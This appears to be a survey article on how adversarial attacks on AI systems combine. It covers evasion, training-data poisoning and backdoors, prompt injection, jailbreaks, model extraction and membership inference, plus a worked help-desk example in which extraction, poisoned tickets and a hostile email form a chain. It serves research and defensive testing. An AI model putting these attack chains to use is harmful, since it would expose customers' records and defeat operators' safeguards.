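# Compositional adversarial robustness: how attacks on AI systems combine, and how to test for it

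## The attacks, and how each is usually tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it, plant false examples in a model's training data, or hide an instruction in a web page that a chatbot will later read. A system has compositional adversarial robustness if the harm stays within a known limit for every combination of the listed attacks that the attacker has the resources to carry out. A combined attack uses two or more attack types for one goal. An attack chain is a combined attack in which an earlier step makes a later one possible or easier.

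Most research has studied the attacks one at a time. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put the literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Wang and Luan (2026) compare their survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, with six earlier ones, each covering a single family of attacks, such as poisoning or model theft.

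### Threat models

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence. Without a threat model, a security claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could change the model's weights.

An attacker's goal usually falls into one of three categories that NIST took from computer security: stopping the system from serving its users (availability), making it produce the output the attacker wants (integrity), or learning something confidential about its data or design (privacy). For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, which means getting the system to produce output that its owner's restrictions forbid.

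An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they have the model's parameters and know how it works, to black-box, where they see only its answers to queries. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, as cryptographers do with keys.

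Access means the attack surfaces the attacker can reach. An attack surface is a place where an attacker can influence or observe the system, such as its training data, its prompts, the documents it retrieves or the interface where it answers queries. The budget limits how far the attacker may change an input, how many training examples they may plant, and how many queries or hours of computing they may use.

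### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use, without changing the model, to produce what is called an adversarial example. The attacker needs control over the input and a way to find a change that works. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small change raises the model's error most. With black-box access, the attacker searches by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

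Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, from targeted ones, which succeed only if it gives the label the attacker chose. An attacker trying to evade a malware detector may care only about getting malware labeled as harmless.

The standard measure is robust accuracy, which is worst-case accuracy over all perturbations of size at most ε. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* with true label *y*, and a perturbation δ:

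$$
\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right]
$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier gives the right label for every permitted perturbation, and 0 otherwise. For images, a common size limit is that no pixel may change by more than ε.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds a perturbation that causes an error for 400 of those 900. Robust accuracy is at most 50%, because a better attack might have broken more images. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, is 400 out of 900, or 44%. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute, so testers approximate it with the strongest attack they have. Random trials are a poor substitute. If a system fails once in a billion inputs,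 a million random inputs have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use much less mathematics. In a study described in NIST's taxonomy, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running an optimiser.

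### Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker puts chosen examples into the data a model learns from. The attacker needs a way to write to that data and, in the simplest forms, nothing else. The attack changes the model's parameters, and so its behaviour towards everyone who uses it afterwards.

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's accuracy on inputs in general, so operators can usually detect them. Others cause errors only on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST's taxonomy traces the first backdoor to BadNets, 2017 work in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any image with the patch.

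A backdoor test therefore needs to measure both the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the accuracy on inputs without it. That accuracy should hardly change, since a visible drop would reveal the attack. The tester also has to state the budget, usually as the number or share of poisoned examples. The attacker acts twice, once during training and again when presenting the trigger, but researchers still count this as one attack type.

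Poisoning is hard to carry out because most people cannot alter a company's training data. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning from the public. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users had corrupted it within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to skew its spam filter, and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, misclassified a ransomware family because it had received near-duplicate samples of it.

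### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material as one stream of text, with no separate channel to distinguish commands from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes text that someone typed into a form.

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text, for example to override the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). In indirect injection, a third party puts the text into a document, web page or email that the system will read later. This attacker only needs to be able to alter one of those sources and may never log in to the system, and the victim is often the user. Both forms change the text the model is working from, not its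 weights.

A prompt injection succeeds when the system follows the injected instructions, for example by forwarding private emails, giving a false summary or refusing to use its search tool. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for AI agents (models that act through software tools), puts hostile instructions into the data that tools return. The tester counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

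A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. The attacker needs only query access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which defeat those of the user. Usage varies. NIST treats jailbreaks and direct injections as overlapping kinds of direct prompting attack, while Wang and Luan group jailbreaks with poisoning, as attacks in which data corrupts a model's behaviour.

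Testers also usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, using a fixed list of forbidden requests such as HarmBench. A person, or more often another model, judges whether each answer actually complied. The judge can be wrong, and an automated attack may learn to fool it without ever obtaining a harmful answer, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A success rate also means little without the number of tries per request, since an attacker with a hundred attempts needs only one to work.

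### Model extraction and membership inference

Model extraction is the use of a model's answers to queries to build a copy of it or recover parts of it. The attacker needs access to the query interface and enough queries. The attack does not change the target. The copy is called a surrogate model, and the attacker can study it without limits.

According to NIST's taxonomy, extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible, so attackers realistically aim for a different model that performs about as well on the same task. Testers typically report how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs, against the number of queries used. When an attack recovers only part of a model, the test is whether that part is correct. Using only queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the undisclosed internal width of commercial language models and one layer of their parameters, up to mathematical symmetries.

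Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. That can be harmful by itself, for instance if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it trains on, so in the simplest method the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. In a stronger method, LiRA, the attacker trains several imitation models on known data, measures how they respond to records that were and were not in their training data, and checks which pattern the target model's response fits better.

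Testers fix a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members) and report the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified), because this shows whether the attacker can identify some people with confidence. Average accuracy over all guesses is misleading. For example, an attack with a true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, would correctly flag 1,000 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. About 99% of the people it flagged would be members, but its overall accuracy would be about 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

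### Adaptive attackers

All of these numbers depend on how hard the tester tried. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, while a static attacker reuses an attack that worked on an earlier system. In older work on images, some defences hid the gradients that attackers use to calculate damaging perturbations, so the standard attacks failed. But the damaging perturbations still existed, and attackers who knew about the defence found them by other methods. Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests with non-adaptive attacks are necessary but of very limited use.

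Six years later Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in the defences of language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate prompts, score them against the defended system and keep the ones that work. Two of the defences make the user's task more explicit, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. The success rate against these two was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both with an adaptive search. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people produced 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the request.

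The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and picked the method most likely to beat each defence. The results are therefore good evidence that the defences can fail, but only weak evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Under a rule in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, a study that tries one fixed perturbation on one fixed defence counts as non-adaptive and cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can try repeatedly.

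### A help-desk assistant

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. A company runs a help-desk assistant built on a language model. Each month the company fine-tunes the model on customers' tickets, which means that it continues the model's training on this smaller set of data. The assistant retrieves passages from the company's documents, reads incoming email, looks up customers' accounts and sends replies. It is a compound AI system, a product that joins one or more models to retrieval, tools and ordinary software. Its attack surfaces, and the tests each would normally get, are these:

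| Attack surface | Who can reach it | Usual single test | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets for monthly fine-tuning | Any customer who files a ticket | Poisoning: add a set number of planted tickets to a trial training run | Attack success rate with the trigger; accuracy without it |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit or submit a document | Indirect prompt injection through planted documents | Attack success rate |
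| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | Indirect prompt injection through hostile emails; evasion through rewording | Attack success rate; accuracy under the worst permitted rewording |
| Questions and replies (the query interface) | Any customer | Jailbreaks and direct injection; model extraction; membership inference on tickets | Attack success rate; agreement of the copy per query spent; true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate |
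| Account lookup and outgoing replies | Anyone who can steer the assistant | Ordinary software test of access rights | Lookups or messages beyond the customer's rights |

The tickets put this company in a similar position to the operators of Tay and the Gmail filter, except that its updates are a month apart. The last row differs from the others because an outsider cannot normally call the account lookup directly. A successful injection does its damage there, because a model that can only talk may give a wrong answer, but one with an account lookup and an outbox can send a customer's records to a stranger.

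Each test in the table is an isolated evaluation, a test of one attack type against a system that no other attack has touched. For example, testers who send hostile emails use a model trained on ordinary tickets, and testers who plant tickets in the training data leave the document store clean.

### Why researchers test attacks singly

There are decent reasons to work this way, most obviously that it makes results easier to compare. A success rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model, and two rates are comparable only if their threat models match. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attackers by their knowledge, constraints and computing effort so that researchers can compare results under defined conditions. Even results for single attacks are often hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that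 papers on defences against evasion and poisoning routinely use different assumptions and methods, which makes their results incomparable. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the 12 defences they tested, because they followed each original paper's own test procedure. Each attack added to a test adds more assumptions that have to match before results can be compared.

Testing attacks one at a time also makes causes easier to find. If the help-desk assistant leaks an account after one hostile email, and nothing else was unusual, the engineers can start by investigating the email. If the leak followed a month of planted tickets, an altered document and the same email, they would have to repeat the test with each element removed. The same reasoning explains why Carlini and colleagues require anyone who claims to have broken a defence to stay within its stated threat model.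 An attack outside that model may be important research, but it doesn't refute the defender's claims.

Compute also limits how many combinations can be tested. One standard automated jailbreak method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short string of text. A poisoning test may need a fresh training run for each setting. The six attack types described here make 15 pairs, or 30 if the order matters. Testing each attack at three budget levels turns those 30 ordered pairs into 270 tests, not counting chains of three attacks.

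Carlini and colleagues give another reason to use narrow tests, taking the small-perturbation threat model for images as their example. They admit that this model matches real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under its artificial limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, so the narrow test is useful for ruling defences out. They also state that passing the test does not imply robustness in more realistic threat models.

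## Why robustness to each attack does not give robustness to their combination

The simplest combination is two changes to the same input. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mislabel a photograph, and can add faint noise or rotate it by a few degrees. Noise and rotation are both forms of evasion, so they involve only one attack surface, but even this example shows where reasoning from single tests fails.

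A threat model that allows a union of perturbations lets this attacker either rotate each image or add noise to it, whichever works better. One that allows composition lets the attacker do both to the same image, in either order.

Testing each attack separately limits the errors possible under a union, where the attacker picks one attack per image. If noise breaks 10% of images and rotation breaks 5%, the attacker can break at most 15%, because every broken image was already counted in at least one of the tests. This limit does not hold under composition, because neither test included images that were both rotated and noisy, and adding the two results does not limit the errors such images cause.

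### Choosing one perturbation from several

Even a union is hard to defend against, because resisting one perturbation can make a model weaker against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple artificial task with two limits on noise. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each input feature (each pixel, for an image). An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes, so the attacker can put the whole change into one feature.

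In their task, each input has one strong feature, which usually matches the correct label, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. A classifier that reads only the strong feature is safe from small changes to everything, but one large change to that feature defeats it. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem: it can ignore a large change to one of them, but a tiny shift in all of them pushes the total to the wrong side. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier escapes this. Let *R*(*f*; *S*) be the error rate of classifier *f* when the attacker uses the worst perturbation in the set *S*. For the noise limits they chose, every classifier satisfies

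$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\right]\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}
$$

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input does just as well. Almost the same result provably holds for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts.

The effect is less extreme on real images. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 71.0% robust accuracy under that noise. When the attacker could choose between noise and rotation, it kept 8.7%. Training on whichever perturbation was worse for each image raised that to 65.7%. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, the same method gave 61.1% when the attacker could choose either. Separate models, each trained and tested on one kind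 of noise, reached 71.0% for ℓ∞ and 66.2% for ℓ1, so a single model that lost no robustness by covering both could have reached 66.2%.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved on earlier training methods, which ran a separate attack for each kind of noise and then trained on the worst result or on all of them. The new method used a single attack that builds its noise in small steps. At each step, the attack computes the best next move under each limit and keeps the one that raises the model's error most. The limits were ℓ∞, ℓ1, and ℓ2, which caps the Euclidean length of the change. Robust accuracy under the union of all three was 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method, and 58.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 42.1%. A CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise alone fell from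 50.7% under that noise to 15.6% under the union.

Their CIFAR-10 model scored 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0% against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise separately, and an attacker who could choose among the three gained only one percentage point over always using ℓ∞ noise. For that model, testing each type of noise separately would have given nearly the right answer, provided the testers ran all three tests.

### Applying several perturbations to one image

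Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes perturbations while keeping the total budget fixed. The attacker might use 30% of the permitted rotation and 70% of the permitted noise on the same image. They ran this attack on the models they had trained to resist the union:

| Data and perturbations | Robust accuracy when the attacker picks one | Robust accuracy when the attacker mixes both |
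|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing noise with rotation lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by 21 points, although the total perturbation allowed was no larger. Mixing two kinds of noise made little difference. Tramèr and Boneh explain this using a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. The damage from a mixture of two noises is then a weighted average of the damage each would do at full strength, so it can't exceed the damage from the more harmful noise alone. Neural networks behave almost linearly close to a given image, so roughly the same holds for them. Rotation moves pixels instead of adding to their values, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for their artificial task, combining it with noise is strictly stronger than using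 either alone, even against a linear classifier.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker more freedom. Its attack applies up to six perturbations in sequence (changes of hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, plus ℓ∞ noise) and adjusts the strength of each to raise the classifier's error. It also searches for the most damaging order. Six perturbations have 720 possible orders, so instead of trying them all, the attack gives each perturbation a weight in each position, blends the perturbations according to those weights, adjusts the weights to raise the error, and then converts them into a definite order.

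Hsiung and colleagues measured robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, while adding perturbations to the attack:

| Perturbations applied | Standard training | Trained against ℓ∞ noise | Trained against composed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
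| The same four and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All six, including ℓ∞ noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Training on composed examples helped a great deal against the first five perturbations, but much less once the attacker added noise. The model trained only against noise did worse than the undefended model under every combination of colour changes and rotation in the table.

The order of the perturbations mattered too. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 10.8% accuracy when the attack applied all six perturbations in random order, and 3.7% when it searched for an effective order. For one of the models trained on composed perturbations, the figures were 32.3% and 21.8%.

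Accuracy falls under Hsiung and colleagues' attack partly because each new perturbation comes with its own full allowance, so the attacker can change more. Isolating the effect of combining requires a fixed budget, which the attacker in Tramèr and Boneh's mixing test had to divide. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading CIFAR-10 models under a standard noise attack and under their composed attack, and found rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38. They conclude that current rankings are incomplete. But the rankings under the random-order and searched-order versions of their own attack correlated at just 0.16, so with ten models much of the disagreement could be due to chance.

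Later work has not removed the trade-off. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers training against noise and 18 other kinds of image change, giving noise more weight made the model more robust to noise but less robust to the other changes. The paper leaves combinations of perturbations to future research. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025), combining changes to the structure of a prompt usually raised the attack success rate against models that read both text and images.

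### Searching for the combinations that matter

Many combinations are useless as tests because they distort the input so much that any classifier would fail, as when a picture is blurred beyond recognition. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for combinations that greatly reduce a model's performance while leaving the input close to the original. It uses four kinds of perturbation at six levels each, including "off", which gives 6⁴ or 1,296 combinations. For images, the four are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. For text and code, they include typos, synonyms and stray spaces.

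TESTNAV scores each combination on how far the model's performance drops and how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals. The best combinations form a Pareto front, meaning that no other combination is at least as good on both scores and better on one. TESTNAV searches for this front with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with random combinations, keeps the best, recombines and alters them, and repeats. It also favours combinations whose scores are unlike the rest, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one part of the front.

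To check the search, Arif and colleagues tested all 1,296 combinations on four benchmarks: one for image classification, one for recognising paraphrased questions and two for writing code. They measured resemblance in two ways on each benchmark, which gave eight fronts to recover. TESTNAV recovered complete fronts up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that also did so, after testing between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations. But on a measure of how early each method finds the front, TESTNAV did best in only three of the eight cases. Simpler searches that merged the two scores into one number did best in the other five. Arif and colleagues also chose TESTNAV's settings using the same four benchmarks, which probably inflates its results.

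Of the 170 entries in the eight fronts, 140 use two or more perturbations, so a tester who tried perturbations one at a time would have missed these. Applying all four at once is not a good strategy either. Combinations of all four make up 48% of the space but only 13% of the fronts, while single perturbations make up 1.5% of the space and 18% of the fronts. A search that looked only for the largest drop in performance found the front more slowly than testing combinations in random order, because it kept moving toward combinations that ruined the input.

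TESTNAV tests accidental damage, with no attacker. Each combination applies the same settings to a whole test set in a fixed order, and the score is an average. An attacker could choose the settings and the order separately for each input, so these results probably understate what an attack could do.

### Attacks as steps

Perturbations of an image all change the same picture, but poisoned training data, a hostile email and a stolen copy of a model affect different parts of a system at different times. Describing how these attacks combine therefore requires a record of what each one leaves behind.

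We can keep that record by describing the system and the attacker together as a state *s*. The state includes the model's weights, the system's stored text (documents, emails and any memory of earlier conversations), the permissions of each user and component, and what the attacker knows. An attack step *a* has a precondition (the states in which the attacker can use it), a cost *c*(*a*), and an effect, which is a change to the state. The effect can be uncertain, since a step may work on one try and fail on the next. Harm is the attacker's goal, as defined in the threat model.

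In these terms, an isolated evaluation starts each attack from the clean state *s*₀. With a total budget *B*, it can support a claim of the following form for each listed attack:

$$
\Pr[\text{harm}\mid s_0,\,a]\ \le\ \varepsilon_a \qquad \text{if } c(a)\le B
$$

Compositional robustness is a claim about every sequence the attacker can afford:

$$
\Pr[\text{harm}\mid s_0,\,a_1,\dots,a_n]\ \le\ \varepsilon \qquad \text{whenever } c(a_1)+\dots+c(a_n)\le B
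$$

Here "harm" means harm at any point in the sequence, and the attacker may choose each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. A sequence can be a single step, so a system that meets the compositional claim also keeps harm from each single attack below ε, but the reverse doesn't hold. Both claims cover only the listed attacks, not new kinds.

The chance that a sequence of attacks causes harm is at most the sum of the chances at each step, given the state in which that step begins. Testing each attack in isolation measures those chances only from a clean state. Adding the results therefore gives a valid upper bound if no step changes anything that a later step depends on. A step can violate this condition by changing the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's access, or the contents of the model and its memory.

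An attack can give the attacker knowledge without changing the target. Someone who extracts a copy of the help-desk assistant's model can try thousands of hostile emails on the copy, where the company can't see them, and send only the one that works best. When the company tested hostile emails in isolation, it gave its testers a fixed number of tries against the real assistant, but that limit doesn't apply to tries on a copy.

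An attack can also let the attacker act with someone else's permissions. If a hostile email gets the assistant to call its account lookup, which outsiders can't reach directly, the attacker reaches a component whose designers may have assumed that every request came from trusted software. They might have tested it thoroughly under that assumption. An attack on the lookup, tested in isolation, would then have a success rate of zero only because the attacker couldn't reach the lookup without the email.

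A changed model or memory can affect people and attacks unconnected to the original attacker. Planted support tickets alter the weights at the next monthly fine-tuning, and a planted document stays in the store until someone removes it. From then on, everyone who uses the assistant is using a different system from the one the testers examined. Wang and Luan cite experiments in which poisoned training data made a model much more vulnerable to membership inference.

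### A worked example: 3% or 12%

Suppose the company running the help-desk assistant defines harm as sending one customer's record to another person. Its testers try three attacks separately and count how often each causes this harm. Planted tickets cause it in 1% of attempts, because the extra training occasionally makes the assistant mishandle account details. A hostile email causes it in 2%. Model extraction causes it in 0%, because a copy of the model doesn't contain customers' current records. The testers add these up and report a risk of at most 3% from an attacker who tries all three.

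Now suppose an attacker uses them as a chain. The attacker first extracts a copy of the model, and in 40% of attempts the copy is good enough to work with. The attacker then uses the copy to choose tickets that will teach the assistant to treat a certain phrase as proof of authorisation. Given a good copy, the tickets have that effect in 60% of attempts. Finally, the attacker sends an email containing the phrase, and given a successfully altered model, the assistant sends the record in 50% of attempts. The chance that all three steps work is

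$$
0.40\times 0.60\times 0.50 = 0.12
$$

The chain causes harm in 12% of attempts, four times the reported maximum, even if all three of the testers' measurements are correct. Their email test gave 2% because they sent ordinary hostile emails to an unaltered model, while the attacker sent a specially chosen email to an altered one. The true risk is slightly above 12%, because an attacker whose tickets fail can still send an ordinary hostile email.

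Extraction scored zero even though it made the whole chain possible. If a test counts final harm, any step that only prepares for a later one will score zero. The usual extraction test would have shown the company that copying the model was fairly easy, but not how much a copy would help someone choose poisoned tickets. To measure that, testers would have to give themselves a copy and see how much better their other attacks become.

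### Measuring the interaction

The interaction effect compares the result of two attacks together with what their separate results would predict. Let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be the success rates of attacks A and B alone, *p*(AB) the rate when the attacker uses both, and *p*(0) the rate with no attack:

$$
I = p(AB)-p(A)-p(B)+p(0)
$$

All four rates must refer to the same harm. The last term is there because systems sometimes fail without being attacked. If the assistant sends out the wrong record in 0.5% of ordinary conversations, both single-attack rates already include that 0.5%. Subtracting both rates removes it twice, so the last term adds it back once.

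Suppose planted tickets alone cause harm in 1% of attempts, hostile emails alone in 2%, and the two together, without a copied model, in 10%. If no harm occurs when neither is used, the interaction effect is 10 − 1 − 2 + 0, or 7 percentage points. Testing pairs can still miss a longer chain. If the tickets worked only when the attacker had used a copy of the model to choose them, the tickets and emails together might cause little more harm than they do separately. Testers would then see the 12% harm rate only if they ran all three steps.

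One attack can also weaken a later attack in the same chain. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 experiment in which planting a backdoor in a model made later extraction less effective.

But the interaction effect can also be negative when attacks do not interfere with each other. Suppose two attacks each succeed 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the attacker needs only one to work. Together they succeed 91% of the time, so the interaction effect is 91 − 70 − 70, or −49 points. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so attacks that are already strong leave little room for a positive effect. When success rates are low, independent attacks have an interaction effect close to zero, and a clearly positive value is good evidence that one attack makes the other more effective.

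Negative interactions between attacks help a defender only if the attacker needs both steps or cannot tell that they conflict. Compositional robustness depends on the best attack sequence within the attacker's resources, and an attacker who discovers that a backdoor makes extraction harder can leave out the backdoor.

### What classical security can prove

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem decades before language models, when they tried to build secure systems out of components that had each been proved secure. They found that whether the combined system was also secure depended on the security property and on how the components were connected.

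*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains part of the difference. A trace records one possible run of a system, with its inputs and outputs in order. Some requirements apply to each trace separately, for example that every output must equal the sum of two inputs. An engineer can check such a requirement one run at a time, and a system that meets it will still do so with some of its possible behaviours removed. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had already developed a principle for requirements of this kind, which lets an engineer work out from the specifications of the parts whether the whole system meets its own specification.

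Many confidentiality requirements are different. Suppose a system's public users must learn nothing about the inputs of its secret users. One way to make this precise is to require that anything the public users see could have occurred with any secret input. McLean considers a system that can produce every conceivable trace. It meets the requirement because every public output can occur with every secret input. Suppose the system is then restricted to the traces in which each secret input appears as public output one moment later. The restricted system reveals every secret input, even though each of its traces was also a trace of the secure system. The requirement is about the whole set of possible traces, so checking traces one at a time cannot establish it, and Abadi and Lamport's principle does not apply.

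McLean then worked out which of these requirements hold for a combined system when both of its parts meet them. They generally hold when the two systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the other. They generally do not hold under feedback, in which each system's output can return to it through the other. Noninference, which requires that for every possible run, the same run with all secret activity blanked out is also possible, does hold under feedback. McLean proved that a related requirement, generalized noninterference, holds when one system feeds another, but whether it holds in a feedback loop depends on the details of the systems.

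The help-desk assistant has a loop of this kind, because customers' answers to its replies become tickets, which become the next month's training data. McLean's theorems do not apply to it directly, because they concern what is possible, while the company's risk is a matter of probability. But they do show that secure components can form an insecure whole, and that loops deserve particular suspicion.

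Cryptographers went further and created a definition of security designed to hold when systems are combined. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) describes a framework for cryptographic protocols, the step-by-step procedures computers use to exchange keys or sign messages. The engineer first describes an ideal version of the task, in which a perfectly trusted party does the work. A protocol counts as secure if no surrounding system, however hostile, can distinguish it from the ideal version. Such a protocol stays secure in any context, so engineers can prove each building block secure separately and then assemble them.

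Nobody can yet give a proof like this for a system like the help-desk assistant. The first obstacle is defining the ideal version. The company wants the assistant to follow reasonable requests from customers and ignore hostile instructions in their emails, but no one has written an exact rule that separates the two for every email. Even with such a rule, the company's only evidence that the model follows it would be a success rate measured with particular attacks on particular weights. In 2019, some image classifiers had provable guarantees against small perturbations, but Tramèr and Boneh described these as much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training achieves in tests, and expected the gap to widen for several kinds of perturbation at once.

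Language models also break an assumption behind some older composition results, that adversaries can supply data but not code. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project description, proposes to build on principles for trusted systems that rely on this assumption. The assumption is often reasonable for ordinary software, because a well-written program stores a customer's message without executing it. A language model has no such barrier, so any component that passes it text could also be passing it instructions.

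A composed system can still have firm limits if they are placed outside the model. To prove that a limit holds for every sequence of attacks, an engineer has to find a condition that is true before any attack and that no listed step can make false. A rule in the account software is a better candidate than the model's good behaviour, which fine-tuning can change. Suppose the software returns a record only to a session in which the record's owner has logged in, and neither the model nor the attacker can alter that rule or forge a login. Then planted tickets and hostile emails cannot make the assistant fetch a stranger's record, whatever they do to the model. The proof would cover only that harm. The assistant could still give a customer false advice, or forward the customer's own record to an attacker once the customer had logged in.

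## How poisoned data prepares later attacks

An attacker who poisons training data does the hardest part before the company trains, tests and releases the model. The attacker then returns as an ordinary customer with a question or an email. The poisoned data matter to an attack chain if they make this later step work better than it would against a model trained on clean data.

### How much data the attacker has to plant

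In earlier experiments on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning should get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs a certain share of the text or only a certain number of documents.

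They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They ran each of 24 set-ups three times, which produced 72 models.

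The researchers measured the backdoor by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase above 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

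The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Suppose the help-desk company tests for poisoning by planting 20 tickets in a trial run of 2,000, a rate of 1%, and they have no effect. Its testers can't conclude that 1% is safe in a real run of 100,000 tickets, because at that rate the attacker would have planted 1,000.

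The pretraining backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool in a particular situation might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They call earlier findings on survival inconclusive. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The study is therefore good evidence that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack from a web page to a deployed assistant.

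### Poisoning followed by privacy attacks

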